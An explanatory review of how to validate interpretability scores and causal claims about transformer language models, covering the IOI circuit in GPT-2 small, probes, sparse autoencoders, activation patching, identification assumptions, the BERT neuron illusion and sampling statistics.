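# How to validate interpretability scores and claims about what AI models compute

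## Interpretability scores, claims and the methods behind them

Interpretability research examines the insides of trained neural networks to find out how they arrive at their outputs. Developers choose a network's design, data and training procedure. Training then sets millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody writes down what those parameters end up doing. Interpretability researchers try to work this out afterwards. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

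Interpretability findings usually come as a number, an explanation in words, or both. A paper might report that a direction in a network's internal values encodes sentiment, or that a group of components picks out the right name in a sentence. A model's outputs alone cannot show whether such claims are true. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models can give identical answers while one relies on a robust method and the other on a brittle shortcut.

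### Inside a transformer

Most current interpretability research studies transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019). An activation is any number or vector that the network computes internally while it processes an input.

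The vector at each token position then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two updates and adds them to the vector:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

In this equation, $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, $\text{Attn}_\ell$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads, and $\text{MLP}_\ell$ is the contribution of its multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Because every component takes its input from this sum and adds its output back, a researcher can isolate a single component's contribution.

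Attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head computes a query at the current position and a key at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position receives. The head then takes a weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values, and adds the result to the residual stream. Researchers can therefore study both where a head attends and what it writes when it attends there.

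MLP blocks work on one position at a time. A block multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. The numbers in the longer list are the block's neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

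### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

A small task called indirect object identification (IOI) recurs throughout this literature. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, meaning the person who receives the drink. "John" is the subject, and his name appears twice.

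The main measure of success is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A positive value means that the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so a difference of $d$ makes "Mary" $e^d$ times as probable as "John". Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and found a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 35. The right name beat the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences, but its average probability was only 49%, because the model also assigned probability to words other than the two names. The reported success rate can depend heavily on how strictly success is defined. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives GPT-2 small's accuracy on IOI as 79.7%. That paper chose the task because the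 answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and earlier work offers an account of the mechanism to compare against.

That account is a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections said to carry out the task. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers, and the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed contains 26 of them. It is meant to find all the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left over.

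At the second "John" in the example, Duplicate Token Heads attend back to the first "John" and record its position. Induction Heads, which depend on Previous Token Heads in earlier layers, provide much the same signal. At the end of the sentence, S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) use this signal to change the queries of the Name Mover Heads, so that those heads attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. The circuit also includes Negative Name Mover Heads, which make the model less likely to output the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may limit the loss from confident mistakes. Finally, Backup Name Mover Heads take over the copying when a researcher disables the ordinary Name Movers.

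### What each method produces

Input attribution assigns a number to each part of a model's input, such as each word of the IOI sentence, for a given output. Plotted over an image or a sentence, the numbers form a heat map, often called a saliency map. A common version computes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel or token, which estimates how much the output would change if that part changed slightly. To score the map, researchers remove words and run the model again. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes two such scores. Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction changes when the top-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency measures how closely the prediction matches the original when only those words are kept. Heat maps rely on the assumption that words contribute independently of one another, which the paper reports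 without endorsing.

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations from a chosen place in the model, with a label for each input. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation, $W$ and $b$ are learned parameters, and $g$ converts the result into a prediction. The language model stays fixed. Researchers usually report the probe's accuracy on examples not used in training. In the IOI case, one could take activations at the second "John" and train a probe to predict whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. High accuracy would mean that the position is recoverable from those activations, but, as Barez and colleagues stress, it would not show whether later layers use it.

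Probes can only look for a property that somebody thought of beforehand. Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, start without labels. Their motivation is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features than it has dimensions, each as a direction in the space of activations. An SAE takes in a large collection of activation vectors from one place in the model and learns a dictionary of directions from which it can rebuild them, a few at a time. In the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the reconstruction of an activation $\mathbf{x}$ is

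$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j \, \mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_j$ is a learned direction, $\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$ is a constant offset, and $z_j$ measures how strongly direction $j$ is present. Researchers call each of the $m$ learned units a latent. An encoder computes the strengths as $\mathbf{z} = f(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}})$, where $f$ sets most of them to zero. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error $\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2$ plus a penalty $\lambda \sum_j |z_j|$ on the total strength, and the choice of $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents (32 per activation dimension), of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time.

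Papers on SAEs usually report two numbers together. Sparsity, written L0, is the average count of active latents per input. Explained variance measures the quality of the reconstruction:

$$\text{Explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|\mathbf{x} - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}]\|^2\right]}$$

Explained variance is one minus the ratio of the SAE's mean squared error to the error from always guessing the mean activation. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, 0 means no improvement on the mean, and 0.8 means that the remaining error is a fifth of the original variance. The score doesn't measure what the SAE's directions represent, so even an SAE with a high score leaves them unlabeled.

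To describe a latent, researchers gather the inputs on which it is most active and ask a person or a language model what those inputs have in common, such as legal terminology. To compute an automated interpretability score, they have a second language model use the description to predict where the latent is active in new passages of text. The score measures how well the predictions match the real activations, for instance as a correlation or as the share of correct predictions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that one can describe a component by what makes it active or by what follows once it is active, and that a good description preferably covers both. The automated score tests only the description of what makes it active.

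Ablation and activation patching change the model's activations and measure what happens to the output. Ablation removes a component's contribution by putting zero, an average or a value from another input in its place. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of two prompts, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". A researcher runs the Italian prompt, saves one component's activation, inserts it into the run on the French prompt, and sees whether the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome". The method picks out components that carry the difference between the prompts. It gives no information about what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. For a set of components $S$ and an input $x$, the usual score is the change in output,

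$$s_S(x) = M(\text{normal run on } x) - M(\text{run on } x \text{ with } S \text{ replaced})$$

where $M$ is some measure of the output. In IOI it is the logit difference, so a large positive score means that the model's preference for "Mary" depends on those components. Wang and colleagues mostly used a finer variant, path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes to later components. They began at the logits, found the heads with the largest direct effect there, then looked for the heads that affected those, and so worked backwards to the start of the circuit.

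The usual score for a finished circuit is its faithfulness, or how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behavior. Running a circuit alone means ablating everything outside it. Wang and colleagues ablated only the attention heads outside their circuit and left the MLP blocks intact. They replaced each ablated head's activation with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This average preserves where names appear but not which name occurs twice. The full model's mean logit difference, $F(M)$, was 3.56, and the circuit's, $F(C)$, differed from it by $|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46$. This gap is 13% of $F(M)$, so the circuit's faithfulness is often given as 87%. They also proposed tests of whether the circuit leaves out heads that matter or includes heads that do not.

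### A score, a description and a claim

Papers often move from a number to a statement about the model within a paragraph, and the steps between are easy to miss. Wang and colleagues' test of the Name Mover Heads illustrates these steps. They took the vector at a name's position early in the network, passed it through a head's matrices as if the head attended only to that name, and checked whether that name was among the five tokens the result favoured most. All three Name Mover Heads passed in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with fewer than 20% for an average head.

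The 95% figure is a score. It is the result of a particular procedure on particular data, and anyone who repeats the procedure can check it. "This head copies whatever name it attends to" is a description of a component. It goes further than the score because it covers sentences outside the sample and cases where the head divides its attention. Sharkey and colleagues advise treating every such description as a hypothesis until someone has tested it. "GPT-2 small completes these sentences by discarding the repeated name and outputting the other" is a claim about what the model computes. It is true only if the descriptions of several kinds of head are right, the heads pass information to one another as proposed, and the model's answer depends on that process.

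A reader can accept any of these and still doubt the next. The 95% can be correct even if the head does something broader than copy names. The head might also copy names exactly as described while another part of the model determines the answer. Similarly, a probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the property, and an SAE can have high explained variance even if its latents aren't the concepts the model works with.

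### Why there is usually no answer key

We know the right answer in the IOI task ("Mary", not "John"), but not the mechanism GPT-2 small uses to produce it. The model learned its parameters from text, and no document records which algorithm they implement, so there is no known algorithm to compare the circuit with. The same problem applies to SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues observe that without a known list of a model's true features, it is hard to tell whether an SAE has found them.

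Researchers who set the weights of a toy network by hand know its algorithm, so they can check whether an interpretability method recovers it. Sharkey and colleagues cite a circuit-finding tool that its developers tested this way. Korznikov and colleagues did something similar for SAEs. They built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions so that they could compare the learned dictionary with the true one. Such tests show how a method behaves when the truth is known and simple, but researchers can only infer from them how it behaves on a trained language model.

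Human ratings of an explanation can't establish whether it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to humans. People can't judge faithfulness by inspection because, as Jacovi and Goldberg put it, "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". For a similar reason, they reject human-written explanations as a standard of comparison. Such explanations record how a person thinks the task should be done, but an interpretability method should be able to explain the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

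The distinction matters in practice. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasons. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge has no reason to distrust it. Showing that explanations help users does not prove they are faithful. In another hypothetical case, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon get better at spotting errors because the sensible-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, even though the highlighted text did not affect any of the model's decisions.

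Researchers cannot directly observe a model's reasoning, so they use indirect tests such as deleting words, replacing activations or running a circuit alone. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their results can vary across tasks and models. A claim that an explanation is faithful therefore means little unless researchers name the test they used.

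Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and a determined critic can nearly always find one. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task and set of inputs. The 87% for the IOI circuit is a graded score of this kind. It applies to GPT-2 small, on sentences from 15 templates, when the heads outside the circuit take their average values over sentences with three unrelated names.

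## Stating the claim and the evidence it needs

Chat models refuse some requests, such as requests for instructions on building a weapon. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a model's activations that separates the prompts it refuses from the prompts it answers, and calls it "the refusal direction." This could mean that a probe can use the direction to predict refusal, that adding the direction to the activations makes the model refuse, or that the model computes a value along the direction to determine whether to refuse. Each claim needs a different experiment, and an experiment that supports one can leave the others unresolved.

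### From a sentence to a quantity

Statisticians call the exact quantity a study is after its estimand. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define it as the quantity that would answer the question of interest if one could compute it exactly. An estimator is the procedure that approximates it from data. For the reading on which the direction makes the model refuse, a suitable estimand is

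$$\tau(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[P(\text{refuse} \mid do(h := h + \alpha v),\, x) - P(\text{refuse} \mid x)\big]$$

$h$ is the activation at a chosen layer, $v$ is the direction, $\alpha$ is how strongly the researcher adds it, and $D$ is the distribution of prompts. The $do$ notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that the researcher sets the activation from outside while the rest of the network runs as usual. The estimator could be as simple as counting refusals on a few hundred prompts, each run with and without the addition.

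Defining each symbol requires a choice that the loose sentence left open. $D$ might contain harmful requests, harmless ones or ordinary web text, and the choice can change the answer. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes a refusal feature that researchers found with a sparse autoencoder on chat-formatted data. The feature failed to generalize to web text in the same model.

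Whether a component looks important also depends on how the output is measured. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical audit of a study of a model that flags urgent medical cases. The study scored components only by the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors compare the logits of "urgent" and "non urgent" instead, several components that looked important have almost no effect, or a negative one. Less visible choices in the analysis can matter as much. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), the most common conclusion (41.1% of analyses) attributed a model's behavior to early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) attributed the same behavior to late layers.

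The claim also needs to be specific enough that some result would count against it. To test "this is the refusal direction," a reader would first have to guess what it meant. A testable version, with invented numbers, might read: "In this model, adding $v$ at layer 14 with strength 8 raises the refusal rate on harmless chat requests from below 5% to above 80%, and random directions of the same length do not." Anyone with the model could measure those refusal rates and find out whether the claim is false.

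### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and Joshi and colleagues apply them to refusal. Evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one.

At the level of association, a researcher only observes the model. Given prompts labeled by whether the model refused ($y = 1$) or complied ($y = 0$), the researcher tests whether the activation $h$ helps to predict the label, that is, whether $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. An accurate probe shows that refusal is decodable from this layer. It doesn't show that the model represents or computes refusal there, because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the activation and the refusal. For example, the probed layer might encode that a prompt mentions weapons, while the model computes the refusal elsewhere.

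At the level of intervention, the researcher replaces or shifts the activation and compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$ with the ordinary refusal rate $p(y)$. The estimand $\tau(\alpha)$, ablation and activation patching all belong to this level. A clear effect supports the claim that intervening on this activation changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, since other components might produce the same effect and the direction might mix refusal with other concepts. It also doesn't show that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

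A counterfactual question concerns one case that has already happened. Suppose a jailbreak $x_0$ produced the activation $h_0$ and a harmful answer $y_0$. Which activation would have led the model to refuse that same prompt? The answer applies only to that run unless further assumptions extend it to other prompts. In Pearl's three-step method for such questions, the researcher infers the background factors that shaped the observed run, changes the variable of interest, and works out the result with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that standard activation patching performs only the second step and lacks the causal model that the other two require. They therefore regard most "counterfactual" claims in interpretability as interventional claims worded as counterfactuals.

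This boundary is harder to draw for a neural network than for a patient. A doctor can't give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment, but a researcher can rerun the same prompt through the same weights with one activation changed and see exactly what that edit does. The rerun still doesn't show what the model would have done had it recognized the request as harmful. The researcher would also have to know which activations amount to recognition and what else would have changed along with them. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers.

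A claim can also go beyond its evidence without changing level. If ablating a circuit changes a behavior, the experiment shows that this circuit matters for the behavior. Calling it "the circuit" implies that no other circuit could account for the behavior, which the experiment did not test. Joshi and colleagues call this an identification gap. An estimand is identifiable when the available evidence rules out other values for it, and here the evidence fits several explanations equally well.

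### How often the wording outruns the evidence

To measure the problem, Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers from 2021 to 2026. They gave each claim two levels, one for its method and one for its wording. For methods, probing counted as association and patching as intervention. For wording, "correlates with" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual.

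Of the 185 claims with a usable score, 53.5% had wording above the level of their method. Most of these were one level too high, typically a patching result described as "the circuit". Two levels too high were 12.4% of all claims, such as a probing result reported with "encodes". The rate was about the same in abstracts (53.3%) as in the rest of the papers (52.9%), so a lack of space doesn't explain the pattern.

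According to the appendix, Claude Opus 4.5 read the papers, extracted the claims and assigned the levels, with human oversight. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84% needed no correction. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then classified all 186 claims using the same instructions. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.66 for the level of the method and 0.56 for the level of the wording. The researchers had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance, so the models agreed well enough about methods but not about wording, where the supposed overreach lies.

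The headline figure is therefore uncertain. The seven models found gaps in between 34% and 66% of claims, and Opus 4.5 itself found them in 41.9% when given a single fixed prompt. Because the models learned from overlapping text, even strong agreement would have shown only that their judgments were consistent, not that they were correct.

The coding rules also raise the figure. Joshi and colleagues gave "may encode" the same level as "encodes" because a hurried reader might miss the hedge. When they stopped counting 12 claims whose gap rested only on a definite article or a conventional verb, the rate fell to 47.0%. They also classify the most important verb, "encodes", inconsistently. Their instructions for annotators place it at the counterfactual level, but a checklist for authors in the same appendix classifies "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. Under the checklist, a probing result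 reported with "encodes" has no gap.

Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. For example, several groups had replicated one paper whose wording was up to two levels stronger than its methods supported. The audit does establish that the field's verbs have no settled meaning. Authors can avoid the ambiguity by naming the experiment in the claim, as in "refusal is decodable from layer 14" or "adding $v$ raises the refusal rate".

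### Validation is not identification

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, object more to what papers leave unstated than to the verbs they use. They stress that "validation is not identification". A validation score, such as a patching effect or a circuit's faithfulness, measures the result of an experiment. Identification requires explaining why that result singles out the proposed mechanism. If adding $v$ raises the refusal rate from 5% to 80%, the experiment validates $v$ as a way of controlling the model. To conclude that the model uses $v$ when it refuses a harmful request on its own, one must also assume, among other things, that adding $v$ did not activate a normally dormant pathway.

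Lin and Liu list such assumptions for four families of methods. In one of them, causal abstraction, a researcher writes down a simple causal model, such as a short algorithm, matches each of its variables to a part of the network, and tests whether changing those parts has the effects the causal model predicts.

| Method | Result usually reported | What a causal claim also assumes |
|---|---|---|
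| Activation patching | Change in the output, such as the logit difference | The chosen components cover every causal pathway; patching activates no dormant parallel circuit; the output measure captures the behavior in question |
| Sparse autoencoders | Change in behavior when a researcher activates a latent | The dictionary matches the model's own features; no latent splits into simpler ones; each stands for one concept; together they cover everything causally relevant |
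| Causal abstraction | Alignment score | The match between network and algorithm survives interventions; the search found a real match and not a statistical artifact |
| Probing with ablation | Change in behavior after ablation | The concept sits in single neurons or a small subspace; ablation removes all of it; the change in behavior reflects that concept |

In any row, the score can be good even if the assumption is false. For instance, if ablating the neurons linked to a concept changes nothing, the model may not use the concept, or it may store the concept across many neurons that the ablation missed.

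Lin and Liu first audited ten well-known papers, chosen deliberately, to see whether they state these assumptions. One person coded all ten. Every abstract made causal claims, eight implicitly and two explicitly, and none stated a basis for identification. No paper had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. The coder found no tests that could refute a paper's claim, though three papers had a partial sensitivity analysis. Five papers treated a validation score as causal support outright, and three did so in part.

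The coder recorded no falsifiability test for the indirect object identification paper by Wang and colleagues, one of the ten papers. That seems harsh, because Wang and colleagues checked whether their circuit left out heads that mattered, and a bad result would have counted against their claim. Lin and Liu classify completeness as a validation metric, even though the first assumption they list for patching is that the circuit is complete.

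In a larger audit, two people independently coded 30 papers on the same four questions. Cohen's kappa, like alpha, corrects for chance agreement.

| Question | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of claim in the abstract | 80% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Assumptions stated | 57% | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Falsifiability test | 77% | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Validation score used as causal support | 77% | 0.43 | 0.40 |

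Lin and Liu found that 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a validation score as causal support, depending on how they resolved disagreements. They put more weight on their finding that none of the 30 had a dedicated section on identification assumptions. However, the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research strand, venue and year. Abstracts don't contain such sections, so a count of zero was almost inevitable and isn't evidence about the body of the papers. The only evidence about full texts comes from the ten-paper audit.

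Lin and Liu take their remedy from econometrics, where authors who claim a causal effect are expected to say early on what makes it identifiable. An interpretability paper would state in its abstract whether its claim is causal and, if so, name the identification strategy. A numbered section would then list each assumption with the reasons for believing it. For each core assumption, the paper would also include a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of the finding that would count against it, and explain how the conclusions change if the assumption fails. In the indirect object case, the authors would list and test the assumption that patching activates no parallel circuit.

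### Criteria for a good explanation

Stating assumptions makes a claim easier to challenge, but researchers also need to know what a strong claim looks like. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a checklist for judging whether any experiment could refute a paper's main claim. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences. It found formal definitions of what an explanation should achieve in only 11% of the papers, while 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. Human answers matched the model's on 88% of 25 spot checks, a small sample. If the figures are roughly right, many papers measure faithfulness without first formally defining what an explanation should achieve.

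Lee and colleagues hold interpretability claims to three standards. A claim is falsifiable if a test or intervention could in principle prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the method yields the same mechanism across runs and under small perturbations. It is predictive if researchers can use it to predict what will happen under conditions nobody has examined yet.

Lee and colleagues' main example shows why they think the first two standards are necessary but insufficient. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and picks the masculine "el doctor". A researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine form. In the training data, every doctor is a man and every man mentioned is a doctor, so the neuron could respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men, which would not. Both explanations fit the data however often the researcher repeats the experiment. Telling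 them apart requires new sentences, such as one about a male nurse, which should activate the neuron only if it responds to men. Lee and colleagues rate attention maps as meeting none of the three standards, probing as clearly meeting only reproducibility, and sparse autoencoders as failing reproducibility.

Even careful work can leave more than one possible explanation. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism, and a third that later found both partly right. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw on the philosophy of science for reasons to prefer one explanation over another. They first require a valid mechanistic explanation to concern the network itself (not, for example, the software around it), refer to real entities inside the network, trace a step-by-step causal chain, and be falsifiable.

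We can then compare valid explanations by what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Accuracy is the probability that the explanation $E$ gives to the data it was built on, $P(\mathbf{x}_T \mid E)$. Fruitfulness is the same quantity for data that was unavailable when the explanation was built, $P(\mathbf{x}_I \mid E)$. A precise explanation concentrates its predictions and so rules out more. For example, "This direction has something to do with refusal" is hard to contradict mainly because it predicts little. Unification means connecting separate observations, and lawfulness means drawing on general principles about neural networks. Simplicity can mean few entities, a short description or a short program, and these measures may rank explanations differently.

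Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small edit improves the balance between accuracy and complexity. Formally, the explanation sits at a local maximum of

$$hv(E) = \log P(\mathbf{x}_T \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k$ measures complexity. Suppose that the refusal direction fails on jailbreaks that use role-play, and the researcher adds "except in role-play". The exception raises $k(E)$, so it pays for itself only if it improves the fit by more than that. A claim that survives by collecting exceptions scores worse and worse on this measure, even though it never quite contradicts the data.

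On these criteria, Ayonrinde and Jaburi find sparse autoencoders too easy to vary, because researchers can enlarge the dictionary or allow more active latents without a clear justification. They rate circuit explanations as falsifiable, meaning that this type of explanation can be refuted. Lin and Liu's less favorable coding of the indirect object paper reflects whether that particular paper tried to refute its explanation. Circuits do worse on unification, since researchers usually study them one at a time. All these ratings are Ayonrinde and Jaburi's judgments, and the formulas are hard to apply to explanations in ordinary language, which rarely assign probabilities.

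### Objections to formal disclosure

Some researchers see interpretability as engineering or description, and think it doesn't need the tools of causal inference. Lin and Liu partly agree. Their protocol applies only to papers that use causal vocabulary, so a paper that describes its result as what a probe can decode doesn't have to list its assumptions. Moshkovitz and colleagues likewise mainly criticize methods that promise to be useful to somebody, not research on model internals for scientific understanding. But the exemption is harder to use than it sounds, because a descriptive paper would have to avoid "encodes", "mechanism" and perhaps "circuit", and annotators in the audits often couldn't agree on which sentences were causal.

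A stronger version of the objection holds that practical success is enough. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and colleagues think researchers should choose measurable tasks related to their final goal and judge methods by results on those tasks. If steering with $v$ reliably produces refusals, it may not matter whether $v$ is the model's own variable. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it carries over to the real one, and that probes built on sparse autoencoders have failed when the data changed. Lan and colleagues add that someone still has to define what "steers well" means. These replies are convincing for a safety filter that will face new attacks, but less so for exploratory work, where Joshi and colleagues concede that local success might be enough.

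Others think that formal standards are premature in such a young field and could discourage new methods. Lin and Liu answer that they impose no particular causal framework and only ask authors to state what their experiments already assume. Lan and colleagues want community guidelines that are minimal and open to revision, and argue that drafting should begin while the field is still growing. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that many current methods are too flawed to be worth building theory around. They answer that the foundations they propose are clear goals and evaluations, which would also apply to future methods.

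A stronger objection is that authors will paste in boilerplate. Lin and Liu propose that reviewers learn to tell substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones, and Lan and colleagues caution that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor. Whether disclosure makes claims more reliable in practice remains untested, because Lin and Liu found no paper that met their standard and so had nothing to compare the others with.

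## Choosing the examples and planning the analysis

A claim such as "this neuron detects song titles" covers every text the model might process, but the researcher who makes it may have read only ten or twenty. Whether those texts support the claim depends on how the researcher found them and how many other neurons, layers and measures the researcher tried first. Both are easier to control before computing any scores than to reconstruct afterwards.

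### The BERT illusion

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the meaning of neurons in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, by reading the sentences that most activated each one. BERT's final layer computes 768 numbers for a whole sentence, and they treated each number as a neuron. Their 624,712 sentences came from four datasets: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

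Among the Quora questions, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took objects out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Each list looked like clear evidence, so a researcher with only one dataset would have had no reason to doubt it.

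To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences without knowing how the lists had been made. The lists covered 25 randomly chosen neurons, 33 random directions (arbitrary mixtures of all 768 neurons) and 29 random sets of sentences. Two annotators judged each list, and both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions, but for only 14% of the random sets. The average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

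Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, the datasets occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from a different region in each dataset. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so a top-ranked sentence's neighbors tend to rank highly too, and the list then describes that neighborhood rather than the neuron. Third, people see patterns too readily. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per list and another reported 1.6. Unusual sentences made the illusion worse, with the most isolated 1% of Quora sentences filling 48% of all top-ten places, but the illusion remained after the researchers removed them.

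### Sampling across the whole range

Top-activating examples have limits even when they come from several datasets. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows that asking people whether the top inputs fit a description measures only recall, the share of strongly activating inputs that the description covers. "A sentence in English" would have perfect recall for almost any neuron in the BERT study. The test misses inputs that fit the description but don't activate the neuron. It also misses inputs that activate the neuron weakly, as Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*.

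A better sample covers the whole range of activations. One can sort all inputs by activation, divide them into bands, and draw examples from each. Bolukbasi and colleagues used five equal bands and counted how often each word appeared in each band. If a neuron tracks a concept, related words should become steadily more or less common from one band to the next. This would happen by chance in $2/5! = 1.7\%$ of cases. Within a single dataset, between 23% and 30% of neuron–word pairs showed a steady trend, but only 1.9% did so in all four datasets. If the datasets were independent, chance would produce steady trends in all four for only about one pair in 13 million. So BERT does have some directions with a general meaning, but lists of top sentences are a poor way to find them.

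Drawing inputs uniformly at random is the simplest way to avoid selection, but it wastes effort on rare concepts. If one image in a thousand shows a lizard, a random sample of 100 will probably contain none. Importance sampling draws the informative inputs more often and then corrects for having done so:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[h(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right]$$

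Here $p$ is the natural distribution of inputs, $q$ is the one the researcher samples from, and $h$ is the quantity to average. Suppose that strongly activating inputs make up 1% of the data, and the researcher draws half the sample from them. Each strongly activating input gets a weight of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, and each other input gets a weight of $0.99/0.5 = 1.98$. Oikarinen and colleagues tested the method on neurons in an image model. They favored images that activated the neuron and that a second model, which takes little compute to run, matched to the description. They needed about 30 times fewer labels than with uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy.

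The choice of neurons needs the same care as the choice of inputs. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) evaluated 300 neurons drawn at random from about 1,700 whose descriptions had already scored at least 0.8. The paper states the pool and how the neurons were selected, so readers know that its results apply to neurons with high-scoring descriptions, not to neurons in general.

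### What a run of successes shows

Suppose a researcher checks $n$ randomly sampled cases and all of them fit the description. If the description fails on a share $p$ of all cases, the probability of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Cases checked, all fitting | Failure rate could still be as high as |
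|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Ten successes out of ten are therefore compatible with a description that fails a quarter of the time. For larger samples with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. With 30 examples, a single failure raises the bound from 9.5% to about 15%.

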